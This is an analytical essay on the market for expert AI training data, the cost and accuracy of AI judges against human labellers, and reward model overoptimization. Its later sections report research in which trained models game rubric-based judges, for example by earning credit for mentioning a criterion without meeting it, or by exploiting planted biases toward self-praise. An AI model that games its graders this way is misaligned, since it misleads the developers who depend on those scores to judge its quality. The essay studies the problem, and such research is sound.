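Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains why such workplaces are in demand. Programming agents improved quickly partly because programmers had put so much of their work online, and because it is easy to check whether code works. Most professions have no such record. A petroleum engineering textbook, for example, won't show how an engineer combines readings from a well with old files and specialist software to decide what to do next. Handshake therefore looks for people who have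 done the job, recreates their files and tools, and designs tasks with scoring standards. Shao's *Startup Ooak says it tops $100m in annualized revenue* (2026) reports that Ooak, a Paris startup, licenses corporate data and builds similar environments.

A simulated workplace for the merger model might contain the target's accounts, a spreadsheet program and an e-mail system. A program could check that the AI used the latest accounts, that its spreadsheet balances and that it did not send the buyer's highest price to the seller. These checks provide outcome rewards, so such workplaces allow more office work to be checked automatically, which supports the case for separation. But the recommended price is still a matter of judgment, and someone who knows the work has to decide which results to check.

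### The growth of the market

The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives the most detailed figures for any of these companies. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About $559 million of that (91%) came from companies that make AI models. Its leading customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Gross revenue is everything that customers pay, including the contractors' wages. Qiezi (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, writes that about two thirds goes to the contractors. That is roughly $410 million for the half-year, which leaves Mercor with a little over $200 million.

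The Information reported that Mercor's revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 was up 70% "from all of last year", which puts revenue for the whole of 2025 at about $361 million. Average monthly revenue in the first half of 2026 was therefore about 3.4 times the 2025 average. The summary instead says that revenue grew 70% year on year, which is implausible if the half-year also exceeded all of 2025. Year-on-year growth of 70% would mean that Mercor made about $361 million in the first half of 2025 alone. For the full year to stay below $614 million, revenue would then have had to fall by at least 30% in the second half, while the company was expanding rapidly.

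Annualized revenue, the other common measure, is a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12. Mercor co-founder Brendan Foody said in July that the company's figure had passed $2 billion in June, according to *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026). That implies revenue of about $167 million in June, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. Both figures can be correct for a company growing that fast, but Mercor has not earned $2 billion in a year. In November, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced the funding round that valued the company at $20 billion, twice its value in October 2025.

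Figures for its rivals cover different periods and need similar care.

| Company | Reported revenue | Period and measure |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million | First half of 2026, gross |
| Mercor | Over $2 billion | June 2026, annualized |
| Handshake (AI training only) | Nearly $1 billion | April 2026, annualized and gross |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 |
| Scale AI | $870 million | 2024 |
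| Ooak | Over $100 million | December 2026, annualized |

Handshake's rise was the steepest. The Information reports that its annualized revenue from AI training rose from between $5 million and $10 million to $550 million in the year to January 2026. In late August, Lord still put the business at about $1 billion and said he could see $2 billion ahead. Either growth had slowed since April or he was using a rounded figure. Handshake pays 60–70% of this revenue to its experts.

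The figures for Surge and Scale come from weaker sources. *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) gives Surge's 2025 revenue. OODAloop's *Scale AI’s bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*, which summarizes a Reuters report, says Surge's revenue passed $1 billion in 2024. If both are right, Surge grew by less than 40% in 2025, far more slowly than Mercor or Handshake.

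Some of the newer companies' growth may have come at Scale's expense. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025) reports that OpenAI stopped using Scale after Meta, an OpenAI competitor, invested $14.3 billion in it. Such a shift in revenue between suppliers does not show that developers are spending more overall. But Scale's 2024 revenue was less than half of Mercor's annualized figure for June 2026, so customers leaving Scale could account for only part of the increase. Investors expect the growth to continue. Deutscher's *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation* (2026) reports that Snorkel, another supplier of training data, raised the money in September.

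### How much the spending proves

The spending supports the second premise of the pressure argument, that training on signals correlated with quality improves the product. It also counts against the claim that pretraining and automatic checks supply most of what customers want. Developers seem willing to pay more for better judgments. TBPN Digest reports that Surge charged two to five times Scale's rates, though developers may also have been paying for reliability or faster service.

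Lazarus reports that hackers took an estimated four terabytes of Mercor's data in a March 2026 breach, including records of how Anthropic labels safety data and how Meta builds its reinforcement learning systems. Meta suspended its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July. Foody said that every leading lab had expanded its business with Mercor since the breach, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's suspension. But Mercor's annualized revenue doubled in about four months, so other developers evidently thought its services were worth the risk of exposing their methods.

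The leaked records also show that not all of this spending is for fine-grained grading. Some of it pays workers to flag safety failures, which a defender of coarse oversight would want developers to buy. More of it goes to programming, where automatic checks already work well. Palazzolo's *General Catalyst Backs Coding Data Startup Proximal As It Reaches Revenue Milestone* describes an "insatiable appetite for data" among leading developers, especially in lucrative fields such as software engineering.

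A developer could pay bankers to test each finished model without ever using bankers' rankings in training. Mercor sells expert judgments for both evaluation and training, and its revenue figures combine the two. An evaluation often leads to training, though, and can end up supplying the training signal. According to Riley, Mercor builds each corporate customer a benchmark based on that company's own standards, and post-training starts from there.

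Even a complete breakdown of the spending would not show how much worse a model would be without the experts. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of AI services a year, keeps half of that after the cost of running its models, and spends $100 million on expert judgments. The purchase pays for itself if it raises sales by $200 million, or 2%. The developer would therefore make the same purchase whether going without the judgments would cut its sales by 3% or by 30%, though it could probably absorb the smaller loss and might not survive the larger one. The developer may also be wrong about the gain, or may be buying mainly because its rivals do.

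The spending is stronger evidence that AI feedback has not replaced experts. Payments to experts kept rising even though developers could have asked AI models for the same rankings and rubrics at much lower cost. AI models may still do most of the grading, because Mercor's accounts include an expert's pay for writing a rubric but not the developer's computing costs when an AI judge applies it thousands of times. Handshake is also developing an automated grader, Gandalf, to reduce its reliance on people.

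Mercor's forecasts suggest that experts will receive a smaller share of its revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026, and the company expects 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. If contractors account for nearly all of the direct costs, their share of each dollar of revenue would fall from about 73 cents in 2025 to 44 cents in 2030. Total payments to them could still grow. Mercor expects annualized revenue of $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. Even at the 54% share implied for 2027, contractors would receive about $1.5 billion a year, compared with $1.3 billion at June's rate.

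Lord argues that demand for people to teach models keeps growing because each new generation of models needs more complex tasks, even though teaching a model a skill should in principle reduce the demand for people to teach it again. This argument fits the way rubrics work. Once a model earns full marks on every memo about supplier contracts, the rubric no longer separates better memos from worse ones, and the developer has to buy a harder task. Demand can keep growing this way only while experts can set tasks the model fails and recognize better answers.

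Mercor also expects its mix of customers to change. It forecasts that model makers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, with AI startups and large companies providing the rest. Foody describes companies training a capable open model for their own needs at a fraction of the cost of building a leading one. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor also hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers. If these plans succeed, a developer that declined to train on bankers' rankings might lose business to its own customers as well as to other labs. For example, a bank could buy the rubrics, train an open model on them and use it for merger work.

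### Checkable and open-ended work

Expert judgments matter most for the pressure argument if models learn open-ended work poorly from automatic checks alone. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. A model could, for example, become excellent at reconciling accounts but remain mediocre at valuing a company. Such a gap would count against the view that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to everything else.

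AI agents have improved quickly at open-ended work, as measured by the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index to measure how often agents complete real, paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

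A pass rate can make progress look more sudden than it is, because steady improvement doesn't raise the rate until the work matches the professional's. If quality varies across projects along a bell curve, going from 2.5% to 41.3% takes an improvement in quality of about 1.7 standard deviations. That is less dramatic than a sixteenfold increase, but still a very large gain for about a year.

The result makes it hard to argue that AI has stalled on open-ended work. It doesn't refute Kapoor and colleagues, since the gap can still widen if AI improves at open-ended work but improves faster at checkable work. Claude Fable 5.2 also fell short of the professional on nearly 59% of the projects.

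The cause of the improvement is much less clear. The score rose while developers were greatly increasing their purchases from Mercor and Handshake, so expert rubrics may have contributed. Larger models and training on checkable tasks may have contributed too. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, roughly half the score of Fable 5.2. Both companies are Mercor customers, so access to Mercor does not by itself explain the difference.

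The index also covers only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examines 29 other tests of AI agents, chosen for their quality and economic relevance, and compares them with an official list of 923 occupations. Only 208 occupations had at least one task covered by five or more questions. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits if people think more are needed. It also acknowledges that its initial list of tests was incomplete, which makes coverage look lower than it is.

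The map could help separate the possible causes of the improvement. It shows that the tests cover many of a lawyer's tasks but almost none of a legal secretary's or court clerk's, though AI could affect all three jobs to a similar degree. If developers buy expert judgments in roughly the same pattern, researchers could write new tests for all three jobs and compare progress over several generations of models. Equal progress would suggest that skills carry over without much help from expert grading. If models improved mainly at the lawyers' tasks, a developer that gave up expert judgments would probably lose a good deal of quality.

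## Why cheap AI feedback replaces human labels

Developers who buy rubrics from experts often have an AI model do the grading. An AI judgment can cost a few cents, while an hour of an expert's time costs $100 or more. Competition gives developers no reason to use a signal that costs more than the resulting improvement is worth. For many kinds of work, AI feedback is cheap enough that cost is no longer an obstacle, but it helps only if the AI judges are accurate enough and their mistakes tend to cancel out.

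### How an AI judge produces a signal

To compare two analyses of the same merger, a developer can give an AI judge the client's request and both analyses, marked A and B, and ask which is better. Lambert explains that developers used to check which letter the judge gave a higher probability of coming next. They now more often let the judge write out its reasoning before it chooses.

The order of the analyses can affect the judge's answer, so a careful developer asks twice, once in each order. If the judge gives one analysis an 80% chance of being better when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the developer can average the two and record 70%. The developer can then use this label in place of a banker's choice, either to train a reward model or to adjust the merger model directly toward the preferred analysis and away from the other.

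A developer can also give the judge written principles. Anthropic did this in Constitutional AI, a method published in 2022 that was the earliest documented large-scale use of AI-generated data for RLHF. In one stage, a model criticizes its own answer using a principle, such as truthfulness, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model to imitate the final version. In the other stage, a model compares two answers using a principle, and these comparisons replace human ones in RLHF. For merger advice, a principle about disclosing debts might lead the judge to prefer a plain analysis that mentions the pension shortfall over a more polished one that omits it.

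Principles apply to many tasks, while a rubric usually covers one. Experts can write rubrics, but so can AI models. Lambert reproduces one set of instructions for having a model write 7 to 20 criteria per science question, with weights from 1 to 5 and negative weights for common mistakes.

Some researchers automate the process further. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training a smaller judge to match the median scores of several leading models. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained also writes the rubrics used to train it. With methods like these, a developer could train a model on open-ended work without anyone reading its answers.

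*Rubricon* (2026) tested AI-written rubrics by using them to train a 9-billion-parameter model on 1,204 health questions. An AI grader then scored the trained model's answers to 500 other questions against rubrics written by experts. The paper concludes that the AI-written rubrics provide a useful reward. But the same grader also scored the answers in training, so if it overrated a certain kind of answer, training on its scores could have raised the test result too.

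### What developers do now

Lambert finds that AI has replaced people to different degrees at different stages of training. AI models now write most example answers, because they do it better than most people can at scale. Most popular open datasets of comparisons also use an AI judge, as did the developers of Tülu 3. The developers of SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, two open models from 2025, used comparisons that needed no judge. They took the preferred answers from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, assuming the larger model's answers were better.

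Other companies combine sources of feedback. NVIDIA has used human comparisons from Scale AI alongside AI feedback. Cursor, which makes programming software, had a model check the work of its Composer 2.5 coding model against a list of common bugs and insert hints where it found one.

The leading labs say much less about their methods. According to Lambert, they still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage, even though academic experiments find that AI comparisons work about as well. He recommends that newcomers start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback later. The rapid growth of Mercor and its rivals is consistent with continued demand for human feedback.

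Paying for a human label also does not guarantee an independent human judgment. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), a study of safety tests, required annotators to confirm that they had used no AI tool, but still had to discard one file because its labels exactly matched those in another. If an annotator secretly uses a chatbot, the developer pays the human rate for an AI label.

### The price of a label

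*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early comparison of AI and human feedback, estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The human figure was based on a published price of about 11 cents per 50 words and an example of 304 words. The estimates left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI system.

The gap has since widened. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a human comparison at $1 or more, sometimes over $10, and that of an AI comparison at less than one cent. Having an AI grade answers against a rubric can cost even less. *Autorubric* (2026) reports spending about $12 on an AI judge for a 50-step training run. Each step used 32 prompts with eight answers per prompt, so the judge graded 12,800 answers for about a tenth of a cent each. The cost of having experts curate the rubrics did not grow with the number of answers.

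Long documents cost more to judge. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a merger analysis runs to 65,000 tokens, having Astra compare two of them and write 2,000 tokens of reasoning costs $1.12. With GPT-6.2 Sol, at $2 and $10, the same comparison would cost 28 cents. A banker who spent an hour on it at $150 an hour would cost more than 130 times as much as Astra.

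### A test where the right answer is a matter of judgment

Cheap AI feedback is useful only if AI judges do better than chance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. A program can't check whether such a proposal is good, just as it can't check whether a recommended merger price is right.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals. Ten people with six months to four years of experience in AI safety research scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team then kept 92 pairs of proposals that one scorer had rated at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence about both. To estimate how well people would do, they compared that scorer's preferences with scores from others who had not taken part in the same discussion. The two agreed 77% of the time.

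The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen researcher 60% of the time, narrowly above chance. Every other model scored within the range explainable by guessing. All the models had come out within about a year, and the newest were not reliably better at this task than the oldest.

Some of the errors followed a pattern. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this.

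The test measures agreement with experienced researchers, who may be wrong, so a model with better judgment would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. A commenter on the *TASTE* post also objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. The result is weak evidence of how well either would do with a day's work, but developers who need thousands of labels cannot spend a day on each.

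### Why a worse judge can be the better buy

A developer can make up for a less accurate judge by buying more labels, as long as the mistakes are independent. Count each correct label as +1 and each incorrect one as −1. A judge who is right with probability p then scores, on average,

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

This is the useful part of the label, and the rest is noise. Averaging n labels shrinks the noise in proportion to the square root of n, so the information in each label grows roughly with (2p − 1)². For judges who are right 77% and 60% of the time, the ratio is

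(0.54 / 0.20)² ≈ 7.3.

The developer therefore needs about 7.3 labels from the weaker judge to replace one from the stronger, so a weaker judge that costs a tenth as much per label is the better buy. A more exact formula, which accounts for the smaller spread in an accurate judge's labels, raises the ratio to 9.9 and leaves little margin. Random mistakes in the reference labels do not affect the 7.3, because they pull both judges' scores toward 50% by the same proportion.

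For merger analyses, the price gap is much wider than ten to one. Suppose bankers are right 77% of the time and charge $150 per comparison, while a comparison by Astra costs $1.12. More labels also require more analyses to compare, and a new pair costs $5.20 to write at Astra's prices. The table shows the cost of matching the information in one banker's label.

| Judge | Accuracy | Labels needed | Cost of judging | Cost including new analyses |
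|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 77% | 1 | $150 | $155 |
| AI | 70% | 1.8 | $2 | $12 |
| AI | 60% | 7.3 | $8 | $46 |
| AI | 55% | 29 | $33 | $184 |
| AI | 52% | 182 | $204 | $1,152 |

On these assumptions, the AI judge is better value if it is right more than about 55.4% of the time. If AI labels cost a tenth as much as human ones and the analyses cost nothing, it would have to be right 58.5% of the time. Cheaper judging therefore makes worse signals worth using, as we would expect from the pressure argument. Small differences in accuracy near chance also matter a lot in the table. A judge with 50% accuracy provides no information at any price, and a test with 92 pairs cannot reliably distinguish 52% from 60%.

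### When the mistakes point the same way

The calculation fails if the judge keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the better merger analysis is the longer one in half of all pairs. An AI judge biased toward length might pick the better analysis in 90% of those pairs but only 30% of the others. Its overall accuracy would be 60%, the same as Fable 5's on TASTE.

With enough labels, a reward model learns to pick the longer analysis, as the judge usually does. Its accuracy then falls to 50%, because the longer analysis is better in half the pairs.

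Even a mild tendency to err together limits what a developer can buy. If any two labels have errors with a correlation of ρ, then n of them carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent labels. When ρ is 0.1, a thousand labels are worth about ten independent ones, and a million are worth hardly any more. Ten independent labels at 60% accuracy carry about as much information as 1.4 at 77%. A developer with an unlimited budget for this AI judge would learn less about a pair of analyses than from asking two independent bankers.

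Bankers also share mistakes, for example if they all learned the same valuation methods. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" while AI data is low-noise and high-bias. He notes that AI judges tend to favor long answers and answers that resemble their own. If he is right, buying more labels helps least with the judges that are cheapest to use.

Adding AI labels to human ones does not always help. In one *RLAIF vs. RLHF* experiment, a model trained on both won slightly less than half of its comparisons with a model trained on human labels alone.

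Comparing the judgments of several AI models may not expose a bias they share. *RUBAS* (2026) had models from three companies write rubrics for 200 training tasks about the safety of AI agents. The rubrics gave broadly similar scores, and those from GPT-5.1 stayed stable over five attempts. But a version revised by people was generally stricter. A developer who checked only whether the AI rubrics agreed with each other could miss that they were all too lenient.

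In other tests, AI judges disagree a good deal, so they cannot share all their mistakes. In *What Does a Safety Label Measure?*, judges labeled whether an answer refused a request or warned of danger. The researchers predicted that every pair of judges would agree on at least 85% of answers, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 77%. A developer can reduce the errors that judges don't share by combining several judges.

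High agreement can also hide disagreement about the worst outputs, which matter most to coarse oversight. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compares two AI judges on 400 answers to harmful requests. They agreed on 361 (90%), but the second judge called safe 26 of the 62 answers that the first, Llama Guard, called unsafe. Both judges called most answers safe, so they would have agreed about 76% of the time even if each had flagged the same number of answers at random.

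The statistic Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Here it is about 0.59. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) uses the same statistic to compare AI judges with the consensus of two human experts on 400 responses, about half of them failures. A developer choosing an AI judge for a coarse check should look at kappa and at the share of known failures the judge catches. A judge that passed everything would also agree with Llama Guard on 84.5% of the answers.

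A biased judge does more harm when the developer trains a model on its scores, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this problem in training with rubrics. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly.

### The case for an AI judge

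People are not very consistent judges either. Before the researchers in TASTE discussed the proposals, their preferences agreed only 53% of the time, close to chance. Discussion and strong confidence raised this to 68%, and agreement reached 77% only on pairs with a large difference in scores. A developer who buys quick opinions from one expert at a time would probably get agreement closer to 53% on work this hard to judge. It may therefore be fairer to compare an AI judge with a hurried professional, who could be little better.

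AI judges are also easier to improve. Fable 5 scored 48% on TASTE when it used little reasoning and 60% when it used the most. Removing the question that had distracted the models raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, though there were only 18 such pairs. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, one model was trained with an AI judge that had more detailed instructions and reasoned before answering. It won 55–59% of its comparisons with a model trained using a simpler judge.

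A developer who finds a fault in the AI labels can correct the instructions and have the model label everything again. Replacing the 50,000 comparisons that early RLHF used would cost $500 at one cent each, compared with $50,000 at Lambert's lowest price for human labels, $1 each. Human annotators would also have to unlearn the habit that caused the fault before they could relabel the data.

Developers can use a small amount of human judgment to keep the AI judge accurate. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses people's written critiques to train AI judges. Lambert describes research in which AI labels most of the data and people label the difficult cases. If a developer with 10,000 pairs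 of merger analyses sent only a tenth of them to bankers, the labels would cost about $160,000 instead of $1.5 million.

Auditing the judge is affordable too. Bankers could measure its accuracy to within about three percentage points by making a thousand comparisons. This would cost $150,000, or 15 cents per label if the judge then produced a million labels. Two hundred pairs would be enough to expose the bias toward length in the earlier example, if the longer analysis was better in half of them and the shorter one was better in the other half. But the audit relies on the bankers being right, so it would miss this bias if they also overrated long analyses.

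## How far an unreliable signal can be optimized before quality falls

Training on a flawed signal can improve a model for a while. If bankers overrate long analyses, training on their rankings will probably first add missing detail to analyses, which helps clients, and only later add padding. The pressure argument depends on this early gain, since a developer has no reason to train on a signal that never helps. Developers repair only the flaws that somebody notices, so the market view holds only if the later harm becomes visible.

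### Four ways a measure can fail

According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional failure comes from random error in the measure. Anyone who picks the highest scores also picks the luckiest errors. If quality and error both follow bell curves, an analysis that scores s points above average is better than average by

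s × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

When quality and measurement error have equal variance, expected quality rises half as fast as the score, so an analysis that scores two points above average should be about one point better than average.

In extremal failure, a relationship that held in the ordinary range stops holding outside it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer predict wind damage.

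Causal failure occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it used to reflect. For example, a teacher who alters students' grades does not change how much the students have learned.

Adversarial failure involves another party with its own goals. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

### A curve with a peak

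Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a language model could be optimized for a flawed score before its answers got worse. Human labels were too expensive for this, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth and labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

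They used both best-of-n sampling, with the proxy picking the best answer, and reinforcement learning. To compare amounts of optimization, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

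- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's flaws cancel the improvement. The formula for the ideal trained model also uses the symbol β, but there it means the strength of the drift penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

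Suppose a proxy that scores merger analyses has α = 1 and β = 0.25. The gain under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and falls to zero at d = 4.

| Analyses to choose from (n) | Distance d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The proxy score rises the whole time, very roughly in proportion to d. As the number of analyses grew from 147 to 24 million, the developer would see the score about double while the entire gain in quality vanished.

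Only 16 analyses are enough to get 90% of the benefit. This supports the second premise of the pressure argument, that a flawed signal can still improve the product. The curve is also flat near its peak, so a developer who stops somewhat too early or too late loses little.

Generating 24 million analyses of one merger is impractical, but reinforcement learning can pass the peak in an ordinary training run. In the formula for reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Without a drift penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a run that peaked at step 200 would return to its starting quality by about step 540. Adding the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the peak, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

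Random error alone would slow the rise in quality but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which optimization produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. They considered their models too weak for adversarial failure and warned that the formulas might not hold for models capable of it. The experiment also does not account for any difference between the gold model's judgments and what people want.

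Later work found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the rise and fall in quality as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

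### Rubrics and AI judges

A rubric lists what a good answer needs, which might make it harder to exploit than a single score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Scale AI in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. They used either a weak AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and a panel of three leading models checked the judge's decisions.

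With the weak judge, the model increasingly earned credit it did not deserve. The whole panel rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met early in the medical run, and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The weak judge's own score was still at or near its highest when training ended, so a developer relying on it would have seen no reason to stop.

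The judge's most common mistake was giving full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. If a criterion requires a merger analysis to identify the pension debt and subtract it from the price, a model could learn to mention the debt without subtracting it.

The stronger judge made far fewer mistakes. The panel rejected 15–21% of the medical criteria that the judge newly credited, with no upward trend, and the model's HealthBench score was still improving at the end. But the rubric was incomplete. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about one point, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the rubric's weight was for including something, and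 less than 9% was for accuracy or leaving something out.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tracked the rise and fall more closely by having a second, stronger judge grade the model every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. If the training judge had simply been too generous by a constant amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the answers did, though the researchers found other signs that the model was using templates to earn credit.

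Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge to find out when exploitation begins, in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge added half a point whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The model being trained exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones. By that logic, a merger model would quickly exploit a bias toward length, since thorough analyses tend to be long.

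In the two remaining settings, the model never exploited the bias, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature the judge favored by chance. Of the six models that did exploit a bias, two still scored slightly higher than the untrained model on tests of the skill they had trained for, and four scored lower. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training with an unbiased judge raised the score to 47.4. Models trained with biased judges scored 44.4 when the bias favored certain words and 36.1 when it favored self-praise.

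Judge models can have biases that no one introduced deliberately. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that even judges as strong as GPT-4o and Claude 4 could give credit for a word such as "Solution" with no actual solution after it.

### What raises or delays the peak

If a developer could keep raising the peak, overoptimization would be a minor problem. More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The greatest achievable gain grew roughly with

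√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons. If this held exactly, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million would raise the peak by only about 41%. At $150 per banker's comparison, the cost would rise from $150,000 to $150 million. At a cent per AI comparison, it would rise from $10 to $10,000.

The theory also implies that the best KL divergence to stop at grows with log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units. The square-root law still fitted well when the researchers added random noise that changed a third of the labels. They did not test biased labels, which share errors that more data would not remove.

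Larger judges also help. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models against judges of different sizes and used a 32-billion-parameter gold judge to rate the results. A 4-billion-parameter writer reached a peak rating of 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge and 1,488 with a judge its own size. On the usual Elo scale, the writer trained with the larger judge would win about 79% of comparisons against the other.

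A more accurate judge was not always better to train on. Judges that reasoned before choosing were more accurate on fixed test pairs, but training with judges that answered directly produced the higher-rated writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. The researchers had also trained the two kinds of judge differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. When a different judge compared some of the writers, it chose those trained with direct-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the result. Still, a developer who picks an AI judge by its accuracy on a test set may not get the best one for training.

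The gold judge was flawed too, because it missed repetition across stories. In one of the highly rated direct-answer runs, 94% of the writer's stories opened with the same line, which would put off a publisher reading fifty of them even if any single story might impress a reader.

Rubrics that rank the best answers more accurately can delay the point at which quality starts to fall. Zhang and colleagues found that their initial AI-written rubrics picked the better of two strong answers only 40% of the time, counting ties as mistakes, compared with 66% for weaker answers. Refining the rubrics raised accuracy on strong answers to 48%. In long training runs on health and finance questions, models trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained with the refined rubrics held their gains much longer.

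Combining several judges also has limits. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on the average of n unbiased reward models approaches the best achievable result, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n. If the reward models share a bias, training instead approaches the best result for the biased average. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes this kind of failure in practice. A group of AI evaluators gave a smoother reward than a single evaluator, but after enough training the reward still rose while accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell.

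A developer can also collect new labels on the model's latest outputs and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the gain under reinforcement learning. By their formula, four rounds would quadruple the peak gain, though they expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds.

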